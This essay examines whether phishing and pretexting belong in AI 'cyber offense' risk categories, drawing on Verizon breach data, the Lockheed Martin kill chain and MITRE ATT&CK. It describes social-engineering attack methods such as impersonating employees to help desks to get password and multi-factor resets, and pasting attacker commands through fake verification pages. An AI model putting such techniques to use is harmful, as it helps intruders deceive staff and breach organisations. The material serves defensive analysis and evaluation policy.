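# Phishing and pretexting as initial access: do attacks on people belong in cyber offense?

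## How intrusions begin, and the dispute over what counts as cyber offense

A computer intrusion is unauthorized entry into an organization's systems or accounts, usually to steal data, spy or extort money. Security specialists call an attacker's first entry "initial access". Some attackers exploit a flaw in software, some deceive a person who has access or can grant it, and some log in with a password they have stolen or bought. AI developers and governments now assess whether AI systems could help with such attacks, usually under the heading "cyber" or "cyber offense". People disagree about whether that heading should cover deceiving people as well as exploiting software.

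Suppose a company with a few hundred employees has a server that lets them log in from home. The server's software has a known flaw, and the company's technicians have not installed the fix that the vendor released six weeks ago. This delay is ordinary. In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecommunications company, the median time to fix a flaw completely was 43 days, even for flaws that the US government lists as already under attack. An attacker scans the internet for such servers, finds this one and sends it a specially built request that makes it run the attacker's code. The attacker now controls a machine inside the company. They look around, take over an administrator's account, copy the customer files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom.

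Now suppose the technicians had installed the fix on the day it came out. The attacker finds the name of a woman in the accounts department, phones the company's help desk and pretends to be her. The attacker says she has lost her phone and can't log in, and that payroll closes at five, then asks the clerk to reset her password and move her multi-factor authentication (the second proof of identity, often a code sent to a phone) to a new number. The clerk does both. The attacker logs in, looks around, takes over an administrator's account, copies the customer files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

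Everything after entry is the same. The one thing likely to differ is how long the way in stays open, since some footholds last and others end when somebody changes a password, as MITRE's *Initial Access* points out. (MITRE is an American nonprofit research organization, and the page belongs to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of observed attacker behavior.)

Real attackers also use phone calls to gain access. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology (2026) quotes researchers on a group that has called help desks since at least early 2022, impersonating employees and asking for password resets and changes to multi-factor authentication. In a separate campaign in the first half of 2025, callers persuaded employees to give up their credentials and authorize an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate business application. The employers later received extortion notes.

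### The vocabulary

The server story is a case of technical exploitation, which means getting into a system by using a flaw in its software or configuration, without deceiving anyone. People still play a part, because some wrote the faulty code and others were slow to fix it. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) acknowledges that all breaches involve humans to some degree. It distinguishes breaches by whether a human was a "gating factor", meaning that somebody had to pick up the phone, click on an email or otherwise take part for the breach to progress.

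The help-desk story is a case of social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person into doing something that helps the attacker. Some scholars define the term more narrowly. The definition that Mouton (2016) uses also requires the contact, the persuasion or the request to involve something computer-related. That excludes a con man who asks for cash at the front door, but not one who asks for a bank transfer by email.

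Phishing is social engineering delivered electronically, usually to obtain a password or run harmful code. The message typically carries an attachment or a link. MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) also covers messages that only ask the recipient to call a number, where someone directs them to a harmful website or gets them to install remote-control software. Phishing aimed at a particular person, company or industry is called spear phishing, and phishing by telephone or another voice channel is called voice phishing, or "vishing".

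Pretexting is social engineering built on an invented scenario or identity. MITRE's *CAPEC-407*, an entry in a separate list of attack patterns, describes it as "more than just creating a lie", since the attacker may construct a whole new identity to obtain information or get the target to act. The call to the help desk is both pretexting, because the attacker tells an invented story, and voice phishing, because the attacker tells it by phone.

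Credential abuse means logging in with a stolen, guessed or bought password or token (data that a service accepts as proof of identity in place of a password). The attacker in the help-desk story does this too, one minute after hanging up. So a single intrusion can involve both pretexting and credential abuse, and an investigator who knows about the login but not the call will record only the login. This happens often. According to SANS, a security training organization, Verizon's team has explained that phishing accounts for a huge share of stolen credentials but that the team often cannot prove how the attackers got them.

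### How VERIS separates phishing from pretexting

Much of the statistical evidence in this dispute comes from Verizon, which uses a coding scheme called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. Verizon takes cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensics firms and insurance brokers, and converts them all into the same codes. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists seven categories for what attackers or employees did or what happened by accident: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. Each category contains narrower "varieties". The varieties of hacking include brute-force password guessing and SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into a website's input. Phishing and pretexting are varieties of social action.

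Verizon's definition of a breach also limits what the numbers cover. Verizon counts an event as a breach only if an unauthorized party is confirmed to have obtained data. If an event damages the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset without that confirmation, Verizon classifies it as an incident.

The line between phishing and pretexting is harder to pin down because two versions of it are in use. In its 2026 report, Verizon distinguishes them by timing. Phishing is asynchronous, meaning the attacker sends a message and waits for the victim to act on it. Pretexting has a synchronous part, in which the attacker manipulates the victim during a call, text conversation or email thread. Verizon insists on this distinction because companies already train their staff with simulated phishing emails, and such training does little for a help-desk clerk whose job is to help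 callers. The clerk needs business rules for handling reset requests.

The other version distinguishes phishing from pretexting by what the victim gives up. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that matches VERIS terms to MITRE's, reproduces the wording of VERIS version 1.4.0. Its *Phishing* defines phishing as always involving getting data from the victim, and classes a fake Google login page as phishing but not "really pretexting", because it involves little invented scenario. Its *Pretexting* defines pretexting as a dialogue that is built on an invented scenario and, unlike phishing, does not transfer data. Its examples are a fraudulent payment and a change to the bank account on a business's file.

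The two versions classify the fake login page the same way but can differ on the help desk call. The call is pretexting if the test is timing. If the test is what the victim gives up, the answer depends on what the clerk does. A clerk who reads out a new password has arguably handed over data, which points to phishing, while a clerk who only switches the multi-factor authentication to another phone has not. Few people would want the classification of an intrusion to depend on that, and the timing rule seems better for studying how attackers get in. But older pretexting figures may describe something else. When SANS summarized Verizon's 2024 data, it took "pretexting" to be Verizon's name for business email compromise, in which an impostor, often posing as the chief executive, emails an employee without including a malicious link. These made up over 40 percent of the successful social engineering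 attacks in that year's data. Many were presumably attempts to get money without entering any system.

In 2026 Verizon added pretexting to the initial access routes it tracks. The analysis classifies each breach by the first action the analysts can establish. Because pretexting and credential abuse often occur in the same breach, the addition by itself lowered the count for credential abuse. A year-to-year fall in a category can therefore result from changes in classification as well as changes in what attackers do.

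### Getting in and getting paid

The dispute about cyber offense concerns the help-desk call but not the fraudulent bank transfer. In the transfer, a caller poses as a supplier and persuades an accounts clerk to send the next payment to a new account. This is pretexting on any definition, but the caller has not entered a computer system, and the attack is over once the money has moved. The help-desk caller instead gets a working login, and the damage depends on what they do with it.

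The remedies also differ, because a bank can sometimes freeze a payment but cannot recall a copied customer database. *Social Engineering*, a chapter of Verizon's 2024 report, examined cases handled by the FBI's internet crime center. In half of them, victims recovered at least 79 percent of their losses, while in 18 percent no money was frozen. The chapter also mentions the other kind of attack, in which attackers used deception to gain access for ransomware, and gives the breach of the casino company MGM Resorts as an example.

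Common definitions of pretexting do not separate deception that gains entry to a system from deception that obtains information or money directly. Muncaster (2025), in *How to protect your organization from a pretexting attack*, describes an attacker who makes up a story to obtain "valuable information or access to a service or system", and only the second of these is plainly about entry. Some attacks include both kinds of deception. An attacker may phish the password to a supplier's mailbox, then send false invoices from it to obtain a payment. The argument for treating deception as cyber offense applies to the phishing, which gains entry. Whether AI-assisted payment fraud deserves its own assessment is a reasonable question, but the answer does not depend on how intrusions work.

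### What the category decides

A cyber offense category covers the AI capabilities that developers and governments assess because these capabilities could help someone attack computer systems. Its boundary determines which capabilities testers examine before a model's release, which results count as crossing a threshold of concern, and which safeguards the developer then applies, such as blocking certain requests or limiting who may use the model.

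An AI system might be poor at finding software flaws but very good at impersonating people over the telephone. If cyber offense covers only technical exploitation, testers give the system vulnerable software to break into, it does badly, and no cyber safeguard follows. If cyber offense also covers deception that gains entry, testers must also find out whether the system could talk a clerk into resetting a password, and how much it adds to what an ordinary criminal with a telephone could already do (usually called "uplift"). The second test is much more awkward to run because it needs people to deceive or a believable stand-in for them.

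A developer can forbid fraud and impersonation in its terms of use, and close the accounts of people who attempt them, whether or not it counts phishing as cyber offense. The dispute is over whether AI-assisted deception should also count toward the tests and thresholds meant for serious attacks on computer systems.

### The argument for inclusion

The case for putting phishing and pretexting in the category has three premises.

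1. The security profession's own models of intrusion count the deception of people as a step in an attack.
2. Breach data show that attackers commonly take this step.
3. A category of AI hazard should follow how attacks actually happen.

Therefore phishing and pretexting, when attackers use them to gain entry, belong in the cyber offense category.

Anyone can check Premise 1 against published documents. The best-known model, the kill chain, divides an intrusion into a sequence of steps that must each succeed, and MITRE lists both phishing and the exploitation of public-facing software as means of initial access. But being on such a list doesn't settle the question by itself. MITRE also lists hardware additions, where somebody physically connects a device to the target's network, and few people would conclude that AI developers should test whether their models help with that.

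Premise 2 is meant to exclude rare cases, so it does not require deception to be the most common way in. In its 2026 data, Verizon attributes 31 percent of breaches to exploited vulnerabilities, 16 percent to phishing and 6 percent to pretexting. Verizon writes on the report's web page that hackers are "shifting their focus from tricking people to exploiting systems". But deception still accounts for about a fifth of breaches, which is common by any ordinary standard.

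Premise 3 is a claim about what the category ought to be, so no model or count can establish it. The example of the company shows why the premise is appealing. After the technicians closed the route through the server, the attacker used the telephone instead, and an assessment confined to software flaws would have examined only the route the attacker abandoned. But the premise may also be too broad. Buying a stolen password from another criminal is a common way to begin an intrusion, so a category that simply followed how attacks happen would have to include it, although it is hard to see what an AI developer could usefully test there. Supporters of inclusion probably need a narrower premise, that the category should follow the common steps that AI could make easier. They would then have to show that phishing and pretexting are among those steps.

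Opponents reply that a category of AI hazard should be defined by what AI distinctively changes, which they say is technical exploitation alone. Criminals could already write convincing emails and make convincing phone calls, they argue, but finding and using software flaws took scarce skill that an AI system could supply to many more people. Opponents can accept premises 1 and 2 in full, but they dispute premise 3.

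## The Lockheed Martin kill chain and the place of deceived users

The kill chain, the best known of the models that Premise 1 relies on, comes from the American defense company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) describes it in seven phases. Deceived people appear in several places, but mostly as a means of getting harmful code onto a computer. An attacker who only wants a password doesn't need such code.

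### The problem the model addressed

Hutchins and his co-authors worked at Lockheed Martin, and their examples come from attacks on the company. They worried about "advanced persistent threats", well-funded and trained groups that spend years trying to steal economic, military or commercial secrets. By 2011 big organizations had become fairly good at installing software fixes, and antivirus programs had reduced the danger from self-spreading viruses and worms, but these groups kept getting in, often by email. British and American government alerts had already described targeted, deceptive emails in 2005 that installed trojans, which are harmful programs hidden inside something harmless.

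According to Hutchins and colleagues, the usual response to a break-in made two mistakes. It started only after the attacker was inside, and it assumed that the attacker had used a fixable flaw. A team working this way repairs the flaw, cleans the machine and waits, and the attacker comes back using a different flaw. Hutchins and colleagues proposed studying each attacker's whole method instead, for anything the attacker does the same way every time.

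Lockheed Martin took the name "kill chain" from US military doctrine, which divides an attack on a target into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing. It is a "chain" because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. An intruder likewise has to get through every phase, so "just one mitigation" is enough to stop an attempt. Lockheed Martin's paper concluded that attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders, contrary to what most people in the field believed.

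That conclusion depends on defenders adapting faster than attackers, because an attacker who fails once can try something else. The Lockheed Martin paper therefore calls for defenses at many phases and for analysis of even the attacks that failed. If a filter blocks an email because it recognizes the sender, analysts should still find out what the attachment would have done, because the next copy may arrive from an address the filter doesn't know.

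### The seven phases

1. **Reconnaissance** is researching and choosing targets, for example by searching conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses, social relationships or details of the technology in use.
2. **Weaponization** is combining an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) with a trojan that gives remote access. The result is a single package, increasingly a PDF or Microsoft Office file.
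3. **Delivery** is getting the package to the target.
4. **Exploitation** is triggering the attacker's code once it has arrived, usually through a flaw in an application or the operating system.
5. **Installation** is putting the trojan or another backdoor on the machine so that the attacker keeps access.
6. **Command and control** is opening a channel between the machine and a server the attacker runs, which lets the attacker operate the machine by hand.
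7. **Actions on objectives** is doing what the attacker came to do. Usually this means copying data out, but it can also mean damaging data or using the machine to reach others.

People first appear in reconnaissance, where the attacker collects their addresses and works out who knows whom, and again in delivery. Lockheed Martin's incident response team found that from 2004 to 2010 the three most common delivery routes for this class of attacker were email attachments, websites and USB drives. All three usually need somebody to open an attachment, visit a site or plug in a drive. The finding reflects one defense contractor's experience of one kind of attacker, and the team gave no percentages, so we can't infer from it how intrusions in general begin.

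The exploitation phase matters most for Premise 1. Hutchins and colleagues write that the attacker usually exploits a software flaw but could also "exploit the users themselves". Cloppert had been more explicit in *Security Intelligence*, an earlier SANS article with a six-phase version of the chain. In the equivalent phase, the attacker uses a software vulnerability, a human one ("social engineering") or, rarely, a hardware one. In one of his examples, the attacker coaxes a user into running a program attached to an email, which requires no software flaw. So at least one of the model's creators treated persuading a person and exploiting a flaw as two ways to complete the same phase.

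People are also among the defenses. The 2011 paper includes a grid that matches each phase with ways to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the attack, and the entry for detecting delivery is "vigilant user". Lockheed Martin sent its own staff fake phishing emails. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin Phishes Its Own*, employees who fell for one went straight into an interactive lesson on the warning signs and later faced another test. A company representative conceded that users cannot always make the right decision, and that technical defenses then have to catch the malware. The company had 118,000 employees and 30 million emails a day (Lockheed Martin, 2015), so somebody would eventually open a malicious attachment.

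The grid is less helpful on exploitation. For that phase it lists software that detects intrusions on a machine, patching, and data execution prevention, which stops code from running in parts of memory meant for data. Neither patching nor data execution prevention helps when a user has agreed to run the attacker's program. The definition of the phase includes exploited users, but the grid lists no remedy aimed at them.

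### Three emails in March 2009

The paper's case study covers three attempts by one attacker on Lockheed Martin. On March 3, 2009, five employees received an email sent under the name of a real staff member of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society. The email asked for nominations to the society's technical committees and had a PDF form attached. All five had received similar malicious emails before.

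The PDF exploited a software flaw that Adobe had documented on February 19 but did not fix until March 10, so even a company that installed every fix immediately was exposed. Opening the file would have installed a backdoor and then displayed a genuine nomination form, so the reader would have had little reason for suspicion. Analysts found the same form on the society's website, which showed them where the attacker had done some of the reconnaissance.

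Another email, about a missile defense conference, followed a day later. On March 23, an email with the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" arrived with a PowerPoint file attached and no message. The file exploited a flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a fix on May 12, so customers could not patch it for seven weeks after the email arrived.

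The defenders stopped all three attempts, because the attacker kept reusing things:

| | March 3 | March 4 | March 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | Committee nominations | Missile defense conference | Celebrity photographs |
| Software flaw | Adobe flaw, public but unfixed | Same Adobe flaw | Unknown PowerPoint flaw |
| Sender's email address | Address A | Address A | Address B |
| Internet address the sender connected from | Address 1 | Address 2 | Address 2 |
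| Encryption hiding the backdoor | Method X, key 1 | Method X, key 1 | Method X, key 2 |
| Backdoor and control server | Same | Same | Same |

The PowerPoint email had a new sender, new recipients, a new lure and a new exploit. But the attacker had connected from the same internet address as on March 4, hidden the backdoor with the same encryption method and left the backdoor itself unchanged. That was enough for the defenders to recognize the email on delivery. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that an unknown exploit is wasted if the attacker reuses everything around it. They chose this example themselves, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

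Each attempt combined a deceptive email with a software exploit, and would have failed if the employee had deleted the email or the software had not had the flaw. The case study therefore supports the claim that deception is an ordinary part of intrusions, but it contains no example of deception getting an attacker in without an exploit. An opponent of counting attacks on people as cyber offense can fairly say that a test of exploitation skill would have covered the difficult part of all three attacks. The attacker's best exploit even came with the simplest lure, an email about celebrities with no body text, which takes almost no skill to write.

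A supporter of inclusion can point out that the attacker kept the same backdoor for three weeks but never reused an email's subject line or text. The defenders recorded both as clues, along with the technical details. This suggests that lures were already easy to change in 2009, and therefore a poor thing to filter for. It also means that an AI system that writes lures would have saved this attacker very little work.

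### A password obtained by telephone

According to Hutchins and colleagues, the essence of an intrusion is that the attacker must develop a payload to breach a trusted boundary, establish a presence inside and act from there. This describes the March 2009 emails exactly but describes the call to the help desk poorly.

Reconnaissance fits, since the caller had to find the employee's name, but most of the later phases fit poorly or not at all. There is no weaponization, because the caller has no trojan to combine with an exploit. The call delivers a story rather than a package. The attacker does exploit a user, the clerk, but the exploitation phase is supposed to trigger the intruder's code, and the caller has none. Moving the second login check to the attacker's phone serves the purpose of installation, because it gives lasting access, although nothing gets installed. The attacker then logs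 in like any employee, without a hidden channel to a control server. The last phase, in which the attacker copies the customer files, fits well.

The payloads in the paper are code, so calling an invented story the payload stretches the paper's terms. Doing so might still be useful to a defender, since it draws attention to changes in login settings as a place to catch the intruder. But anyone who cites the paper as an authority for classing telephone deception as cyber offense is relying on definitions that the paper doesn't contain.

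Staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee ran into a similar difficulty in *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which applies the model to the theft of about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers from the retailer Target. The attackers had apparently sent infected emails to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that could log in to Target's network for billing. They stole Fazio's login and used it to enter the network.

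The staff put the phishing emails under delivery and noted that Fazio could have broken the chain by training its employees to recognize them. They also discussed the stolen login under delivery, where Target could have broken the chain by requiring a second proof of identity. In their account, exploitation began only when malware inside Target's cash registers started recording cards. Delivery therefore included the deception of a contractor's employee, the theft of a password from the contractor's computer and a login to a different company. The staff worked from press reports and outside analyses, some of them unconfirmed, so the details may be wrong. But the model would make the login hard to place even if every detail were right.

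### Defenses and hazards

The model has a second limitation as evidence in this dispute, which would remain even if every phone call fitted it perfectly. Lockheed Martin built it to help defenders decide where to put their defenses, and the company's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still presents it as a tool for identifying and preventing intrusions. A defender wants to know every point at which an attack might fail, including those that attackers normally pass without effort, such as reading conference proceedings.

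A phase's place in the chain does not show that AI developers should assess it, any more than a place on MITRE's list does. The chain does offer a hint about which phases to assess, because if an attacker must complete every phase, AI help matters most at whichever one that attacker cannot manage alone. That is probably the exploit for a fluent liar who can't program, but it could well be the email for a skilled programmer with poor English. Researchers have since used the phases to organize tests of AI models, but the 2011 paper contains no such measurements.

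Restricting AI help with software exploits but not with deception would work only against attackers who need an exploit and can't get one elsewhere. Cloppert's attacker, who talks a user into running an attachment, doesn't need one. This weakens an argument that opponents of inclusion might base on the "just one mitigation" claim, that developers can leave deception alone because breaking one link is enough.

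### Criticisms and revisions

Security specialists noticed the gap around payloads fairly early. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, complained that the model was entirely about malware. He thought it missed malicious insiders, social engineering, and remote access without malware or a payload. He was right about access without a payload, as the help-desk call shows. He overstated his case on social engineering, because the 2011 paper names users among the things an attacker can exploit, though it has no place for social engineering that produces something other than running code. Engel suggested using software that spots intruders by changes in behavior, and a company he founded, LightCyber, worked in that field. Readers can discount his remedy for that reason and still check his criticism against the 2011 paper.

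He also objected that six of the seven phases concern getting in, while the seventh can take months. *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency* (Malone, 2016) addressed that imbalance by adding two chains, an "internal" one and one for "target manipulation".

*Identification of Attack Paths Using Kill Chain and Attack Graphs* (2022), a conference paper, reports that critics often faulted the model for its focus on malware and its "insufficient support for phishing attacks". All three attacks in the original case study were phishing emails, but the criticism likely arose because only phishing with a trojan attached goes through all seven phases. An email that leads to a fake login page involves no trojan or exploit, so it stops fitting the model at the same point as the telephone call.

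Other critics object to the fixed order. Microsoft notes that attackers don't always follow every stage. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) calls the chain an idealized description and prefers MITRE's catalogue, which imposes no sequence. This objection has less force against Cloppert, who had already written that some phases can happen in parallel and that the early ones can change places. It does apply to anyone who reads the chain as a list of steps every attacker must take.

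The best-known revision is the Unified Kill Chain, which Paul Pols designed in 2017 for his master's thesis at Leiden University, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. (Fancy Bear is a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.) It combines elements of Lockheed Martin's chain and MITRE's catalogue into 18 phases. The fourth is social engineering, which Pols describes as the psychological manipulation of people into unsafe actions. This description doesn't mention a payload, so it fits the help-desk call, which the phases of Lockheed Martin's chain did not. The thesis is therefore a better source for defending Premise 1 than the 2011 paper.

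In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) criticize the original kill chain for squeezing the study of targets into one early step. They describe eight documented campaigns in which attackers researched people on social media, then posed as recruiters or journalists, for example, or telephoned help desks. They also built a system of AI agents that profiles volunteers from their public accounts. It extracted facts with an F1 score of 97.3 percent, a measure that penalizes both wrong answers and missed ones. It also predicted, significantly better than chance, how the volunteers would rank different personalized approaches. This is decent evidence that AI can take over much of the reconnaissance on people, but only indirect evidence about deception, because ranking an approach is very different from falling for it.

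Katos, Rosenorn-Lanng and colleagues (2025), in *So, I climbed to the top of the pyramid of pain*, make a similar complaint about the Unified Kill Chain. They point out that manipulation can come late in an attack as well as early. A ransomware gang may get in without anyone clicking on anything and then use countdown clocks and a chat window to frighten the victim into paying. They propose a separate chain of eight stages for the human side:

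- profiling the target
- assessing the target's psychological weaknesses
- designing a personal approach
- establishing trust
- triggering an emotion such as fear or greed
- keeping the contact going
- steering the target into an action
- covering the traces

An analyst would plot an attack on both this chain and Lockheed Martin's, with a "zero-click zone" for steps that don't need anyone's cooperation. The zone is useful here because it separates the parts of an intrusion that require deceiving someone from those that don't. Katos and colleagues also assert that AI strengthens nearly every stage of their chain, but they offer examples and impressions rather than measurements.

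One of their main examples is the romance scam, which they estimate lasts between three and 18 months. Like the fraudulent bank transfer, it falls outside the dispute about cyber offense. *Cyber Social Engineering Kill Chain*, by Montanẽz Rodriguez and Xu, defines a narrower chain for attacks that use social engineering to penetrate a network, which includes the help-desk call but not the romance scam.

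## How MITRE classifies phishing and impersonation

ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behavior, lists the call to the help desk, which fitted Lockheed Martin's kill chain badly, under several headings. MITRE rearranged some of these in 2026. Anyone who cites the catalogue in support of Premise 1 therefore needs to know how MITRE decides what to include and what the headings mean.

### Tactics, techniques and procedures

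The catalogue began as a tool for exercises in detecting intruders, which MITRE researchers ran from 2010 on a live part of the organization's own network. One team imitated known attackers, another hunted for them, and both needed a shared list of what attackers do. MITRE drew up a first version in September 2013 and published it in May 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The exercises assumed that the attacker had already broken in, so early work concentrated on what happens next. By October 2026, the part that covers company networks and cloud services had 227 techniques under 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

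A tactic is an attacker's immediate goal, such as getting in, staying in or stealing passwords. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. A procedure is what a particular attacker did. For example, Initial Access is a tactic, Phishing is a technique, and Spearphishing Attachment is a sub-technique. Under Phishing, MITRE lists a procedure in which MuddyWater, an Iranian hacking group, emailed its targets from an address resembling one of Microsoft's.

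MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an intrusion need not include every tactic. A tactic describes an attacker's purpose, so the same action can come under different tactics. For example, an attacker may delete files to cover their tracks or to do damage, and only the second purpose falls under the tactic MITRE calls Impact. Knowing only that an attacker sent an email or made a phone call is therefore not enough to identify the tactic.

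### What earns an entry

Strom and colleagues write that MITRE draws mostly on public reports of attacks, because it wants the catalogue to describe things attackers do or probably will do. But most incidents never become public, so MITRE will also consider circumstantial evidence that attackers use a technique. It will even consider techniques that security researchers have published but nobody has yet seen an attacker use, since attackers often copy such research.

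MITRE doesn't select techniques by difficulty or severity. Its template for an entry has fields for the systems affected, the permissions the attacker needs, and ways to detect or prevent the technique, but none for how hard the technique is, how often it works or how much damage it does. Difficulty can even count against a technique, because MITRE prefers to leave out theoretical methods that are too awkward for attackers to bother with.

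Some entries cover actions that are usually innocent. Strom and colleagues mention ipconfig, a Windows command that displays a computer's network settings. Technicians often run it when fixing a bad connection, but MITRE includes it because attackers also run it to learn about the network they have entered.

The number of entries for a method is a poor measure of its importance. Strom and colleagues decide against giving SQL injection, a very common way of attacking web applications, its own technique. They treat it as a detail of Exploit Public-Facing Application because its variants don't differ much in how attackers carry them out or how defenders stop them. On MITRE's Initial Access page, Phishing has four sub-techniques and Exploit Public-Facing Application has none, yet exploited vulnerabilities accounted for almost twice as many breaches as phishing in Verizon's 2026 data.

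Counting procedure examples would be no better. When a report gives enough detail to identify a sub-technique, MITRE attaches the example to the sub-technique alone. This is why its main page for Phishing has only 11 examples, even though the method is common. Most of the 11 come from reports too vague to identify the kind of phishing.

### Where deceived people appear

Five parts of the catalogue deal directly with a deceived person:

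| Entry | Tactic | What the attacker wants the person to do |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing for Information (T1598) | Reconnaissance | Give away information, often a password |
| Phishing (T1566) | Initial Access | Open a file, follow a link or grant access |
| User Execution (T1204) | Execution | Run the attacker's code |
| Internal Spearphishing (T1534) | Lateral Movement | Trust a message from a colleague's hijacked account |
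| Social Engineering (T1684) | Stealth | Do or approve something that will look routine |

Those who would include attacks on people in cyber offense usually have MITRE's Phishing entry in mind. Phishing is one of 11 techniques for Initial Access, alongside the exploitation of public-facing software and the use of valid accounts. Three of its four sub-techniques are defined by whether the deception arrives through an attachment, a link, or a third-party service such as social media instead of company email. In the fourth, Spearphishing Voice, the attacker manipulates someone into providing access through a phone call. This requires no attachment, link or code, so the help-desk call fits it directly, whereas the kill chain had to be stretched to cover that call.

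MITRE is less clear about passwords. Its *Phishing for Information* page says the technique differs from ordinary phishing because the aim is to gather data from the victim "rather than executing malicious code". Taken literally, this puts an email leading to a fake login page under Reconnaissance, along with reading the target's website. That is an odd place for stealing a password that will be used to gain initial access. MITRE doesn't apply the rule strictly either, since its advice on detecting ordinary phishing covers fake login prompts and the suspicious logins that follow them.

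Phone calls have the same problem. Besides Spearphishing Voice, MITRE has a separate entry for calls that extract sensitive information, whether the attacker makes them personally, hires a call center or automates them. A caller who asks which software the company uses is doing reconnaissance, while one who asks for a password reset is trying to gain access, and an attacker might do both in the same call.

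This makes it risky to apply Verizon's percentages to MITRE's categories. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense links Verizon's codes for both phishing and pretexting to *T1598.001 Spearphishing Service*, a form of Phishing for Information. In one example from that entry, an attacker contacts employees about a fake job and uses the conversation to ask about their employer's systems. The Center records only that the codes and the entry are related, and the codes cover much else. Still, adding Verizon's figures for phishing and pretexting does not give the share of breaches that began with phishing as MITRE defines it.

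MITRE's *User Execution* covers cases where a person runs the attacker's code. It describes one way that Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, is distributed. A web page shows a fake test for proving that the visitor is human, which tells the visitor to open the Windows Run box, paste in some text and press Enter. The text is a command written by the attacker, who needs no software flaw. MITRE also describes how Scattered Spider, a criminal group, posed as help-desk staff and told employees to run commercial remote-access tools. In my example the attacker lied to the help desk instead of posing as it, but the result is the same.

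User Execution often follows a phishing email so closely that the same double-click produces both, but it can also happen much later. MITRE's *User Execution* (2020) notes on its page about malicious files that an intruder might leave an infected file in a shared folder and wait for somebody to open it.

Internal Spearphishing also happens after initial access. An attacker who has taken over one employee's account uses it to deceive that employee's colleagues. MITRE has long filed it under Lateral Movement, the tactic of spreading from one system to others. A cyber offense category that stopped strictly at initial access would include a deceptive email sent from outside the company but exclude one sent from a hijacked mailbox inside it. That difference seems irrelevant to testing an AI system's ability to write the email.

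Some deception falls outside all five entries. Under Supply Chain Compromise, MITRE describes attackers who publish a harmful software package under a name that closely resembles a popular one, hoping that a programmer will install it by mistake. This attack deceives a person, but most people would call it technical. Opponents of inclusion who want to limit the category to technical exploitation would have to decide whether it belongs.

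### Social engineering moves to Stealth

MITRE's classification of social engineering changed in 2026. The biggest changes in the previous release, ATT&CK version 18 of October 2025, concerned how defenders detect attacks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Version 19, released on April 28, 2026, split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, a software vendor's guide to the change, tells defenders to ask whether the attacker's goal was "hiding or breaking".

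MITRE also created a technique called Social Engineering, placed it under Stealth, and made two existing entries, Impersonation and Email Spoofing, its sub-techniques. The description closely resembles the help-desk call. It covers attackers who pose as executives, suppliers or help-desk staff, sometimes with AI-enabled voices, to obtain password resets, changes to multi-factor authentication, financial approvals or sensitive information.

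MITRE treats this as a way of hiding, apparently because an employee who has been fooled leaves very ordinary traces. When the clerk resets a password, the logs show an authorized person doing a normal part of the job, whereas an exploit might crash a program or set off an alarm. Another possible explanation is that Impersonation and Email Spoofing were already under Defense Evasion. When MITRE split that tactic, it had to put them in one half or the other, and they fit better with hiding because neither breaks anything.

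MITRE kept Phishing and Spearphishing Voice under Initial Access, though it names both as common patterns of social engineering. D3 Security therefore overstates how much moved when it says that manipulation by email, voice and help-desk channels now belongs under the new Social Engineering technique. MITRE may have left Spearphishing Voice in place partly because, as Strom and colleagues explain, a sub-technique can have only one parent, so it could not belong to both Phishing and Social Engineering.

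An opponent of inclusion could argue that the new arrangement suggests MITRE regards deceiving people as a way to avoid notice, not as a way in. MITRE allows a technique to carry several tactics, and it lists Valid Accounts under Initial Access as well as others. It could have listed Social Engineering under Initial Access too, but it chose Stealth alone.

I don't think the label is strong evidence, because MITRE's own examples contradict it. The description of Social Engineering lists unauthorized access first among the possible results. Under Impersonation, MITRE describes three groups using impersonation to gain access. The criminal group LAPSUS$ called a victim's help desk and posed as legitimate users to get into privileged accounts. Scattered Spider got help-desk staff to reset passwords and authentication tokens, and Storm-1811 posed as IT support "during initial access to victim environments".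 The label reflects only where an editor thought the entry would be most useful, so these records of what attackers did are better evidence.

The new entry also fills a gap in Lockheed Martin's grid of defenses, which offered no remedy aimed at exploited users. MITRE recommends extra verification for help-desk resets. Even pure deception leaves technical traces, so MITRE also suggests that defenders look for password resets and role changes soon after a help-desk contact, particularly outside working hours or from an unfamiliar device.

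### AI enters the catalogue

Version 19 of ATT&CK added entries on how attackers prepare, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques: Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* gives their wording. One covers querying public AI services, for example to learn who does what in an organization, find contact details or develop a plausible pretext. Another covers generating content. Its written sub-technique includes phishing lures, fake job advertisements and decoy documents, and its audio-visual sub-technique includes synthetic voices and video that the attacker alters live during a call.

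MITRE writes that attackers may use AI to translate a lure into the target's language or to imitate the style of somebody the target trusts. Supporters of inclusion can cite this because it connects AI to phishing in a standard reference work. But the entries on content also cover lures that attackers write by hand or pay someone else to write. MITRE does not state in these entries whether lures made with AI fool more people, and its entry template does not require it to find out.

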